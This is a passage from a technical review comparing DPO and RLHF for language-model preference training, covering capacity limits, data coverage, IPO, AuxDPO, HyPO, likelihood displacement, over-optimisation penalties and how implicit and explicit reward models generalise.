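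If the weak classes don't match, which method does better depends on what each class leaves out. Suppose the weak reward model can give response 2 a bonus or a penalty but has to score responses 1 and 3 the same. Fitting it to any comparisons with response 2 gives that response a bonus, so RLHF moves θ in the right direction even when the dataset is unbalanced, and it beats DPO. Now suppose the reward model can give a bonus or a penalty only to response 1, and all three pairs are equally common. Response 1 beats response 3 as often as it loses to response 2, so the best-fitting bonus is zero and RLHF leaves the policy unchanged. DPO reaches 2.08 on the same data.

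### Why the policy may be the weaker model

These results favour RLHF only if the policy is more likely than the reward model to lack capacity. That isn't obvious, because developers often build both from the same pretrained network. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy's target is nevertheless harder to represent than the reward model's.

A reward model only has to score finished responses. A policy writes one token at a time, so it has to judge an unfinished response by where it is likely to lead. Adding up the best policy's probabilities over all the ways of finishing a response gives the correct rule for the next token:

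π*(next token | text so far) is proportional to π_ref(next token | text so far) × exp(value / β)

value = β log [average of exp(r / β) over completions that the reference policy would write after that token]

The value depends on the reward and on the reference policy's probabilities. Suppose a response can begin with opening A or opening B, and the reference policy uses each half the time. Opening B always leads to a reward of 0.5. Opening A leads to a reward of 2 if the rest of the response is correct and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy completes it correctly 10% of the time. With β at 1, the value of A is log(0.1 × e² + 0.9 × e⁰), or 0.49, and the value of B is 0.50. The best policy therefore still chooses each opening about half the time.

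Now suppose the reference policy completes opening A successfully half the time. The value of A rises to 1.43, and the best policy should choose A 72% of the time. The reward of each finished response is the same as before, so a reward model would not need to change, but the policy would need a different probability for its first token.

So a simple reward can require a complicated policy. A program could check a proof with a short list of rules, but a policy that has written one line of the proof needs to estimate whether the reference policy could complete it from there. This is related to the generation-verification gap, which other researchers use to explain the benefits of online training.

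The argument makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that policies are usually the weaker models. The policy starts training as a copy of the reference policy, so it already represents half of the mixture and only has to learn how to change that copy. Explicit reward models aren't always adequate either, since preferences pooled across raters may not fit any single reward. A difference in difficulty matters only if the network is too small for the harder task, which would have to be measured.

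### Experiments with frozen layers

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions by weakening either the policy or the reward model, one at a time. They froze some of the model's layers so that training could change only the rest. They used GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about the helpfulness and safety of responses. They ran each setting with three random seeds.

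As predicted, RLHF did better than DPO when the policy was weakened, and DPO did better when the reward model was weakened.

These experiments used online DPO, which makes the comparison cleaner by removing the difference in data source. But it also means they don't measure how much standard DPO loses with a weak policy. According to the theory, that loss could be larger or smaller depending on which pairs the dataset compares.

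The RLHF arm used a pairwise regression loss instead of PPO. This loss trains the policy so that the implicit reward gap between two responses matches the reward model's gap. When both responses come from the current policy, the loss has the same average gradient as the RLHF objective, up to a constant factor, so it is a reasonable substitute for PPO when testing a theory that assumes exact optimisation. Using it also keeps problems that PPO introduces from being mistaken for effects of limited capacity. But a developer who uses PPO will have those problems, and they could outweigh the effect of capacity.

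The experiments are decent evidence that capacity can determine which method performs better, but much weaker evidence that it does so in the large models people train in practice. Freezing layers deliberately limits capacity, and no one has shown that a model with hundreds of times more parameters is similarly limited when all its layers are trainable. Freezing also changes how quickly a network learns, so a weakened model may lag partly because it needed more training steps. With three seeds and results shown only as plots, it is hard to say more than which method was ahead.

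Shi and colleagues also point to studies of larger models that they consider consistent with their analysis. These studies support the analysis less than they appear to unless they varied only capacity. A more direct test would train policies of increasing size with the same reward model and labels. If limited capacity causes RLHF's lead over online DPO, that lead should shrink as the policy grows.

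### Correcting DPO with auxiliary variables

Gopalan and colleagues tried to repair DPO without going back to a separate reward model. Their method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset δ to the implicit reward of each training response. The loss for a pair becomes

−log σ(implicit reward gap + δ of the preferred response − δ of the rejected response)

The offsets account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express, so that the policy's parameters don't have to. Without restrictions, the offsets could fit every label and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that could be added to the reward without changing the policy RLHF produces. Such offsets exist because, near the reference policy, many rewards differ only in ways that no small change to the parameters could exploit, so RLHF produces the same policy from each of them. Formally, the average of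 δ × ∇ log π_ref over the reference policy's responses must be zero, where ∇ log π_ref is the direction in parameter space that makes a response more probable.

In the three-response example, this restriction requires responses 1 and 2 to have the same offset. AuxDPO then has to match the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, or equivalently 1, 2 and 0. It can do this only with offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 and implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0. With β = 2, this gives θ = −0.25, the same answer as Gopalan and colleagues' approximation to RLHF. Because the fit is now perfect, the answer no longer depends on which pairs the labellers compared most, as long as their comparisons connect all three responses.

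Gopalan and colleagues also simulated this example, with settings that correspond to a β of 1. With 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and five of each other pair, DPO reached θ = 0.40 and AuxDPO reached −0.50. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO reached −0.43, so the correction made little difference once the dataset was balanced. The exact RLHF optimum at this β is close to −1 and has an expected reward of 2.42, compared with 2.20 for AuxDPO. AuxDPO gives θ the correct sign here but only about half the optimal size, because the approximation behind it holds only at larger β.

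They then compared AuxDPO with DPO on three open language models: Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B from Meta, and Qwen3 0.6B from Alibaba. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and RewardBench v2, which has prompts with better and worse responses. In one condition, they trained the models on 80% of a benchmark and tested them on the rest. In the other, they trained the models on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested them on the benchmark. The score was how often a model gave the better response the higher probability.

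AuxDPO improved on the untrained model by more than DPO did in all twelve comparisons. The differences were largest on RewardBench v2 after training on UltraFeedback:

| Model | Change with DPO | Change with AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +14.3% | +32.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +14.1% | +43.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −8.2% | +18.4% |

AuxDPO also did better when Llama 3.1 8B had to write its own answers to MMLU-Pro questions. The model got 25.4% right before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it got 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered its accuracy in several subjects, including law, history and biology. IPO, a variant that replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, beat AuxDPO in one of the twelve ranking comparisons.

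These are large gains, but the language-model experiments have no RLHF baseline. They show that AuxDPO is better than DPO on these tests, but not whether it improves by moving toward the RLHF solution. More specific evidence comes from an experiment with 20 random seeds, in which Gopalan and colleagues varied how much of each network was trainable. AuxDPO's advantage was marked when they trained only the last block of the network, or a small set of added weights within it, as one would expect if AuxDPO compensates for missing capacity.

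This explanation is harder to apply to full-sized training, because the theory assumes far more possible responses than parameters, which leaves room for offsets that RLHF would ignore. A training set has far fewer responses than the network has parameters. UltraFeedback has about 340,000 pairs, so an 8-billion-parameter model has roughly 12,000 parameters for every response in it. Unless the responses' gradients overlap in a very particular way, only all-zero offsets then satisfy the restriction exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. Gopalan and colleagues' implementation for large models avoids this by replacing the exact restriction with a penalty on each batch and keeping the offsets away from zero. Their large-model results therefore come from a method that their theorem doesn't quite describe. The offsets might help for other reasons, such as absorbing mislabelled pairs that would otherwise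 distort the policy.

The same parameter count makes it harder to blame limited capacity for what happens in practice. A network with thousands of parameters per training response can probably fit almost any reward on those responses, but it can't fit the right reward on every response it might ever write. With a finite dataset, that failure is hard to tell apart from a failure to generalise, because the model might be able to express a much better policy that the comparisons didn't lead training to find.

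## When preference data are few or miss important responses

The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum also assumes unlimited comparisons that link all possible responses to a prompt with one another. Real datasets have only a few pairs per prompt, and a model can write far more responses than any dataset could include.

### Responses that no comparison includes

The problem becomes much more serious if the reference policy in the earlier example with responses A, B and C gives C a probability of one in a million and splits the rest evenly between A and B. As before, labellers compare A with B ten times, prefer A seven times and never see C, and β is 1. All four policies in this table minimise the DPO loss.

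| A | B | C | Average DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | one in a million | 0.611 | 0.08 |
| 63% | 27% | 10% | 0.611 | 1.13 |
| 35% | 15% | 50% | 0.611 | 6.26 |
| 7% | 3% | 90% | 0.611 | 12.12 |

As before, probability can move to C without changing the DPO loss, but the move raises RLHF's KL penalty, which is an average over the policy's own responses. If the policy writes C 90% of the time, nine in ten of the values being averaged are 13.7. With β at 1, moving from the first row to the last would improve the RLHF objective only if the reward model scored C more than 13 points above A and B. With β at 0.1, about 1.3 points would be enough.

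*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) expresses this difference as two coverage conditions. It assumes that the reference policy generated the responses in the dataset, so both conditions limit the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). Global coverage requires the ratio to be at most some constant C for every response and every possible policy. Since a policy could put all its probability on a single response, the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. Local coverage requires such a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

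DPO needs global coverage. Suppose its implicit reward has a mean squared error of ε on responses from the reference policy. With global coverage, the resulting policy's score on the RLHF objective is below the best possible score by at most an amount proportional to the coverage constant times √ε. Without global coverage, the shortfall can be infinite. Song and colleagues prove this with an example that has three possible responses, where the reference policy generates only two of them. If the implicit reward is too low by the same small error for both, each gets exp(−error/β) times its ideal probability, and the third response gets the rest. With β at 0.1, an error of 0.01 gives the third response 9.5%, and an error of 0.1 gives it 63%. Because the reference policy never generates that response, the KL divergence in the RLHF objective is infinite, and so is the shortfall.

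RLHF needs only local coverage if the reward model's scores are bounded. A policy that stays at the reference incurs no penalty, so the optimal policy's penalty can't exceed its gain in average score. If every score lies between −R and R, that gain is at most 2R, so the KL divergence is at most 2R/β. Song and colleagues accept that RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO if the third response's score could grow without limit. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards.

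The contrast is less sharp for real language models. They give every response some probability, so global coverage always holds for some constant, but the constant is too large to be useful. For example, a 50-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 1% has a probability of 10^−100. RLHF's guarantee can be nearly as weak. With R at 5 and β at 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 100, and a policy can stay within that limit while writing almost nothing that the reference policy would plausibly write. The theorems show how DPO can fail where RLHF doesn't, but they don't show how often this happens.

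Song and colleagues also tried adding the missing penalty to DPO. Their method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and a KL penalty to fresh samples from the policy. The fresh samples don't need labels. They trained two sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
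|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The fall in KL divergence is far larger than the variation between the three random seeds. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where the standard deviations are about 2.5 points. In a separate test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the model's score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. HyPO's win rates on summarisation were still below published results for PPO, so the missing penalty probably explains only part of DPO's disadvantage there.

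### Pairs whose labels all agree

DPO can also go wrong on pairs that are in the data. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a pair in which people always choose the same response. As with a single label, neither DPO nor an unrestricted reward model has a finite optimum, and training drives the rejected response's probability towards zero whatever the value of β.

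Small samples make preferences look more certain than they are. If 80% of people prefer one response to another, three labellers will all choose it 51% of the time. Most pairs have only one label.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that training with an explicit reward model avoids this problem in practice. Developers regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted and keeps the gaps between rewards finite, so the KL penalty still works. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

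This is plausible, but a finite gap can still be too large. A reward model that is 95% sure of a choice has a gap of about 3. With β at 0.1, the RLHF optimum then multiplies the odds by e^30, or about ten trillion. Developers can also stop DPO early, while the gap is still growing slowly. Under simple gradient descent on one pair, each unit added to an already large gap takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the last. The difference between the methods therefore depends on how closely each fits the labels, which developers can control in both.

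Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) to keep the KL penalty effective even when every label agrees. IPO replaces the reward with the probability that people would prefer a response to one drawn from the policy that produced the dataset. This probability can't exceed 1, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward has no upper limit. The objective becomes

maximise: probability of being preferred − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

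As with DPO, the form of the best policy leads to a loss on stored pairs. Let h be the change in the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. The IPO loss for a pair is then, up to a constant,

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

The loss is lowest at a finite value of h and rises beyond it. If a share p of the labels favours one response, IPO's loss is lowest at h = (2p − 1)/(2β), and DPO's at h = log[p/(1 − p)]/β. The table gives both values for β = 0.1.

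| Share of labels favouring a response | Best change in log-odds, DPO | Best change in log-odds, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

IPO avoids the runaway by optimising a different objective, so its optimum generally differs from the one DPO and RLHF share. It also restrains the policy only on the preference pairs in the dataset. Song and colleagues prove that IPO, like DPO, needs global coverage.

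The experimental evidence for IPO is mixed. In *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), a small-scale test of training methods, IPO's accuracy changed little across values of β, while DPO needed a large β to remain stable. According to the paper's text, IPO did better than the SFT model on unfamiliar puzzles, but according to a figure caption, neither method improved generalisation. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), both DPO and IPO made models significantly worse at mathematics and commonsense reasoning, which the preference data didn't cover. A method with an additional penalty for departing from the reference policy avoided this decline.

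### How many comparisons each method needs

A simple target takes fewer labels to learn than a complicated one, and Shi and colleagues argue that the policy's target is more complicated than the reward model's. They constructed a task in which this difference affects how much data each method needs.

Each response in the task has two tokens. The first token's reward depends on only k of its d features, and the second token's reward depends on a single feature, so the reward model has few weights to learn. The policy must choose the first token according to that token's reward plus the value of what is likely to follow. That value can depend on all d features, so the sum can too, even though the reward depends on only a few.

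Shi and colleagues measure error by comparing the learned reward gap with the true gap on each pair in the dataset, squaring the difference and averaging. With n pairs, the error is on the order of

k log d / n for the explicit reward model, and d / n for DPO.

Yao and colleagues (2025) found that a good reward model could rely on just 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. Suppose 50 of 1,000 features matter (k = 50, d = 1,000). Then k log d is 345, compared with 1,000 for DPO, so the reward model would need about a third as many comparisons for the same error. If only 10 features mattered, it would need about a fourteenth. These figures leave out constant factors that the theorem doesn't specify. If the share of relevant features stays at 5%, the reward model's advantage shrinks as the number of features grows, to a factor of 2.4 at 4,096 features.

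The reward model achieves the faster rate only with an estimator that limits the number of non-zero weights to k and searches for the best set, which is impractical when there are many features. Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical estimator that penalises the weights' absolute sizes, but its error bound, √(k log d / n), falls more slowly as data accumulate. Their proof that DPO can't do better than d / n applies only when n is at least on the order of d², or a million pairs in this example. At that size, d / n is 0.001 and the practical estimator's bound is higher, at 0.019.

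Developers usually train reward models by ordinary maximum likelihood, which doesn't exploit sparsity and has the same d / n guarantee as DPO in this setting. That bound may be loose, but the theorem doesn't establish that this estimator beats DPO. The theorem shows that a simple reward can be easier to learn than its best policy, but standard RLHF would benefit only if neural networks exploited that simplicity without a special estimator.

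An experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that explicit reward models and DPO may perform differently when preference data are few. Starting from the same SFT version of GPT-2-large, they trained either an explicit reward model or a DPO policy on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They used two sets of labels, one for which response was better overall and one for which was safer. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label.

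All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data, so a failure to fit the labels doesn't fully explain DPO's weaker results. But Shi and colleagues didn't tune the settings extensively, and they doubled the number of training epochs for one reward model to raise its accuracy. They also didn't vary how many features mattered, so something other than sparsity could explain the result, such as the architecture, which affects the accuracy of implicit rewards even when data are plentiful.

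### When preferred responses become less likely

The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, even if both become less probable. Yang and colleagues cite work by Fisch and colleagues (2024) in which DPO's implicit rewards grew towards infinity, often leaving even preferred responses with almost no probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "likelihood displacement" to mean a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses while the loss improves.

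Razin and colleagues produced displacement with one prompt and single-token answers, although other researchers had attributed it to limited capacity, long responses or interference between training examples. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. After a round of SFT, Razin's team used DPO to make the model prefer one answer to another, and repeated this on ten randomly chosen prompts.

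Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the average probability of "No" from 85% to 1% at its lowest point. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. This displacement of probability can also be harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%, but variants such as lowercase "yes" took its place.

A language model represents the text so far as a vector, called a hidden state, and every token in its vocabulary has its own output vector. In the last step of the model's computation, a token is more probable when its output vector aligns with the hidden state. A DPO update moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, much of what their vectors share cancels out, and the remaining direction may favour an unrelated or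 opposite token.

Suppose DPO trains a model to prefer "No" to "Never", and the output vectors for "Yes", "No" and "Never" are (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (−2, 1), where the first number represents agreement. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 0), which points towards agreement. If the model starts at 10% "Yes", 85% "No" and 5% "Never", moving its hidden state by (2, 0) changes these probabilities to about 86%, 13% and 0.1%. "No" goes from 17 to 126 times as probable as "Never", so the DPO loss falls, but the most probable response is now "Yes".

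For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). Add up the hidden states along the preferred response to get S⁺ and along the rejected response to get S⁻. The score is then

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

They sorted pairs from UltraFeedback by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and ran DPO on each group. The probability of preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement.

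Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more often. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, and an automated judge preferred refusals to answers that complied. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model chose between them. After training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

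If both responses in a pair are refusals, the pair is like the comparison of A with B, and complying is like C. The label doesn't show whether complying would be better or worse than either refusal. The pairs mainly lacked direct comparisons between refusing and complying. The models had written the responses themselves, so using a model's own samples before training doesn't prevent this problem.

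Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in refusals by adding to the DPO loss an SFT term that directly raises the probability of preferred responses. Training instead on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores increased refusals by more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals dropped again when they kept more. They didn't run RLHF on the same data, so it's unclear how much of this failure is specific to DPO.

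A fall in the preferred response's probability can be an improvement if a better response, missing from the dataset, gains probability. Song and colleagues describe three responses in which the middle one's features are the average of the other two's. Suppose the dataset compares only the middle response with the worst, and people prefer the middle one. DPO raises the weight on the feature that distinguishes them, which helps the unseen best response most. If all three responses start with a probability of one third and the log-odds between the middle and worst rise by 1, the best response rises to 67%, while the middle one falls to 24% and the worst to 9%. An explicit reward model with the same features would generalise in the same way. The shift is harmful when these features are a poor guide to the quality of the responses that gain probability.

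### Over-optimisation and proposed repairs

Over-optimisation occurs when a model gets worse even as its training objective keeps improving. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) discusses two 2024 studies, one led by Rafailov and one by Tang. In both, quality declined as the policy moved away from the reference policy, and it declined more with DPO and similar offline methods than with online ones. Rafailov's team blamed poor coverage, which lets training raise the probability of responses unlike any in the dataset. Tang's team found that coverage and data quality could not convincingly explain the gap between offline and online methods.

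Nguyen and colleagues suggest that DPO's built-in restraint stops working as the policy changes. Let ρ be the change in the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. Near the start of training, when ρ is small, the DPO loss is approximately

0.693 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8

The second term raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the third discourages large changes to the policy. If the pairs were sampled from the current policy, the third term would have the same average gradient as a KL penalty, up to a constant factor. With pairs from the reference policy, the gradients match only while the current and reference policies are similar.

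Nguyen and colleagues give an example with four actions, which the reference policy takes 50%, 10%, 10% and 30% of the time and which have rewards of 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. With β at 1, the best policy takes the second action 18% of the time, and samples from the reference policy still represent its behaviour fairly well. With β at 0.05, the best policy takes that action 99.98% of the time, but 90% of the reference samples are of other actions. As they lowered β, the gradient of the squared term became less aligned with the true KL gradient and sometimes pointed the opposite way.

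Their repair uses importance weights, which adjust for the difference between the policy that wrote the data and the one in training. They multiply each pair's loss by

[π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] × [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

Weighting should slow displacement, because a pair loses weight as training pushes both of its responses down. If both have fallen to a tenth of their reference probability, the weight is 0.01 and the pair has little further influence. In the four-action example, the weighted gradient stayed close to the KL gradient at every β.

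In experiments with language models, Nguyen and colleagues report that the weights reduced over-optimisation and did better than other regularised versions of DPO, especially when β was small. Weights on long responses can be extremely large, so the researchers cap them, which makes the correction approximate. Weighting also can't add comparisons for responses missing from the dataset. Online training can add them as the policy changes, but this requires generating and labelling new responses.

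Chi-squared penalties deal with a weakness in KL divergence itself. As Song and colleagues point out, a policy can stay within a KL limit and still make some responses exponentially more probable than the reference policy does. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a penalty based on the square of the probability ratio. The implicit reward becomes

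β × [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) + log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Suppose β is 0.1 and one response keeps its probability under the reference model. With the KL penalty alone, a response whose reward is 1 higher becomes about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the reference model. With the chi-squared penalty added, it becomes only 8.8 times as probable. Adding this penalty therefore greatly reduces the damage from a mistaken reward, but it also reduces the effect of a correct one.

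The new penalty still doesn't determine the probability of a response that appears in no comparison. If A, B and C have equal reference probabilities and β is 1, a policy that gives them probabilities of 31%, 19% and 50% fits the ten comparisons of A with B exactly as well as one that gives them 6.8%, 3.2% and 90%. Comparisons that include C or a KL penalty on the policy's own samples could distinguish the two policies.

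## Implicit and explicit rewards trained on the same data

Explicit and implicit reward models can start from the same language model and train on the same preference pairs with the same loss, but they compute the reward from different parts of the network. This affects how they score responses that no labeller compared. The explicit model takes the dot product of a trained vector and the hidden state at the end of the response. The implicit model, as in DPO, uses β times the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give the response.

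Their shared optimum doesn't settle what happens with a finite dataset, where both can fit every training pair and still disagree about new responses.

### Earlier measurements

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit reward models on one preference dataset at a time, starting from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but in over 90% on pairs from five other datasets. They report that the implicit model lost 3% accuracy on average under such shifts, and 7% at most. The training differed slightly, because the explicit models had one pass over the data and the implicit ones had two at a lower learning rate.

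The gap carried over to the policies. After DPO, Gemma-2B had a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. Two more rounds of DPO on newly generated responses raised this to 13.9% when the explicit reward model labelled the pairs, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward did. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) also reused the implicit reward in this way, which is attractive because it doesn't require training a separate reward model.

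*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) reports a similar gap on prompts that each call for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. The explicit reward model released with Tülu 3 8B picked the matching response in 62.7% of pairs, while the DPO model's implicit reward picked it in 55.4%. Zhou and Li don't say whether the two were trained on the same data.

Gaps of a few points are common even among explicit reward models. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares three models that share a network and a dataset but have different output layers. Their average benchmark scores range from 62.3 to 66.2.

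### Ranking answers without being able to write them

An implicit reward model is also a policy, and writing a correct answer can be much harder than recognising one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, argue that this added difficulty can't explain the difference in ranking accuracy.

They prove that a policy can rank answers perfectly while almost never writing a correct one. Suppose every correct answer must get a reward at least δ above every incorrect one. Multiplying the reference probability of each correct answer by exp(δ/β), then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, makes the implicit reward of every correct answer exactly δ higher than that of every incorrect one. This increases the total probability of correct answers by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, that factor is about 148, so if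 the reference policy succeeds once in a billion attempts, the new policy succeeds at most about once in 6.7 million.

Razin and colleagues then tried this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but computer scientists believe finding one in a large graph is hard. Each prompt described a random graph with ten vertices. The preferred response listed the vertices in an order that forms a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response in an order that doesn't.

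Both kinds of reward model were trained from Pythia-1B on 1,000 graphs and tested on 200 new ones. Both ranked every training pair correctly. On the new graphs, the implicit model was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. The implicit model also wrote one answer for each of the 1,200 graphs, and none was a Hamiltonian cycle. Other graph sizes, learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

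The experiment is better evidence than the theorem, because exp(δ/β) can be enormous. With the experiment's β of 0.01, a margin of 1 makes this factor about 10^43. A policy with that margin over *every* incorrect response would almost always write correct answers, unless the reference policy's chance of doing so was below about one in 10^43. But the trained model only had to rank one ordering of vertices above another. No comparison covered text that isn't a valid ordering, so the model could assign its probability to such text.

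The result applies only to ranking. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may still explain why policies trained with DPO and RLHF differ, as Swamy and colleagues propose.

### How one update reaches other responses

Razin and colleagues base their own explanation on how one gradient step on a training pair changes the reward of some other response. To simplify the algebra, they freeze the hidden states and train only the last layer, which is the scoring vector in the explicit model and the output vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary in the implicit model.

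For the explicit model, the change is

step size × (hidden state of the new response) · (hidden state of the preferred response − hidden state of the rejected one)

The tokens in the new response affect its reward only through its hidden state. Pretrained networks tend to give similar hidden states to texts with similar meanings, so when training raises the reward of the preferred response, it usually raises the reward of a paraphrase too.

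The implicit reward is built from the log-probabilities of individual tokens, so its change is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in the training response. Each pairing contributes the similarity of the two hidden states just before those tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

coefficient = (1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0) − P(new token | training context) − P(training token | new context) + overlap

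The overlap measures how similar the two contexts are in what comes next. The total adds pairings with the preferred response and subtracts pairings with the rejected one.

The coefficient is positive if the tokens match and often negative if they differ, particularly when each token would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms typically would be. If "yes" and "sure" each have a probability of 50% in both contexts, the coefficient is +0.5 for "yes" with "yes" and −0.5 for "yes" with "sure". Rewarding one synonym can therefore lower the reward of the other.

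For example, suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the only training pair prefers "yes" to "no". "Sure" and "nope" don't appear in training. The reference policy answers "yes" or "sure" 40% of the time each, and "no" or "nope" 10% of the time each. The hidden states after the four answers are:

- (1, 0) for "yes" and (0.9, 0.1) for "sure"
- (−1, 0) for "no" and (−0.9, 0.1) for "nope"

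With a step size of 0.25, the explicit update adds (0.5, 0) to the scoring vector. Suppose the implicit update, with β = 1, multiplies the probability of "yes" by e (about 2.72) and divides the probability of "no" by e, before rescaling.

| Answer | Role in training | Change in explicit reward | Probability after the update | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | preferred | +0.50 | 66.9% | +0.52 |
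| sure | none | +0.45 | 24.6% | −0.48 |
| no | rejected | −0.50 | 2.3% | −1.48 |
| nope | none | −0.45 | 6.2% | −0.48 |

The explicit model now gives "sure" a higher reward than "nope", while the implicit model has lowered the reward of both by exactly the same amount. The update didn't change either token's output vector, so both lost the same share of their probability to "yes". More training on this pair would also change both rewards equally.

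Razin and colleagues prove this in general for frozen hidden states and one-token responses. As long as both models can fit the training set, the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, however long training continues. The explicit model's accuracy depends on the hidden states. With enough training, it correctly ranks at least the pairs that are ranked correctly by the direction separating preferred from rejected training responses by the widest margin. If the hidden state for "sure" resembled the one for "no", the explicit model would rank "sure" incorrectly.

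This dependence on pretrained hidden states may be a drawback. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), explicit reward models built on Llama and Gemma differ in how they score words about agency (individual ability and achievement) and communion (ties with other people). The log-probabilities of the underlying language models differ in the same way.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

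In practice, developers train the whole network on responses longer than one token, so Razin and colleagues tested whether the effect still occurs under those conditions. In their simplest experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement ("A truthful reply is yes") and the rejected ones disagreed ("My judgement: no"). They trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 80 prompts. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly, even for new prompts. When the responses were reworded, as in "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

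That is far worse than guessing, probably because of the wording of the paraphrases. Both of the reworded agreeing answers begin with "My", as do half of the disagreeing answers in training. The reworded disagreeing answers begin with "I", which doesn't start any training answer. If training had led the reward to penalise "My" as a first word, it would get nearly every pair wrong. This would be a clear case of dependence on tokens, but other paraphrases might have given an accuracy closer to 50%.

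The main experiment used six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from each, with three random seeds, on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They checked that both kinds fitted the training data about equally well, with over 99% of pairs ranked correctly. They then tested the models on:

- 200 held-out UltraFeedback pairs
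- the same pairs after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the responses with as few shared words as possible, or translated them into French or Spanish
- mathematics and code pairs from two other benchmarks, RewardBench and RewardMATH

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
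| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

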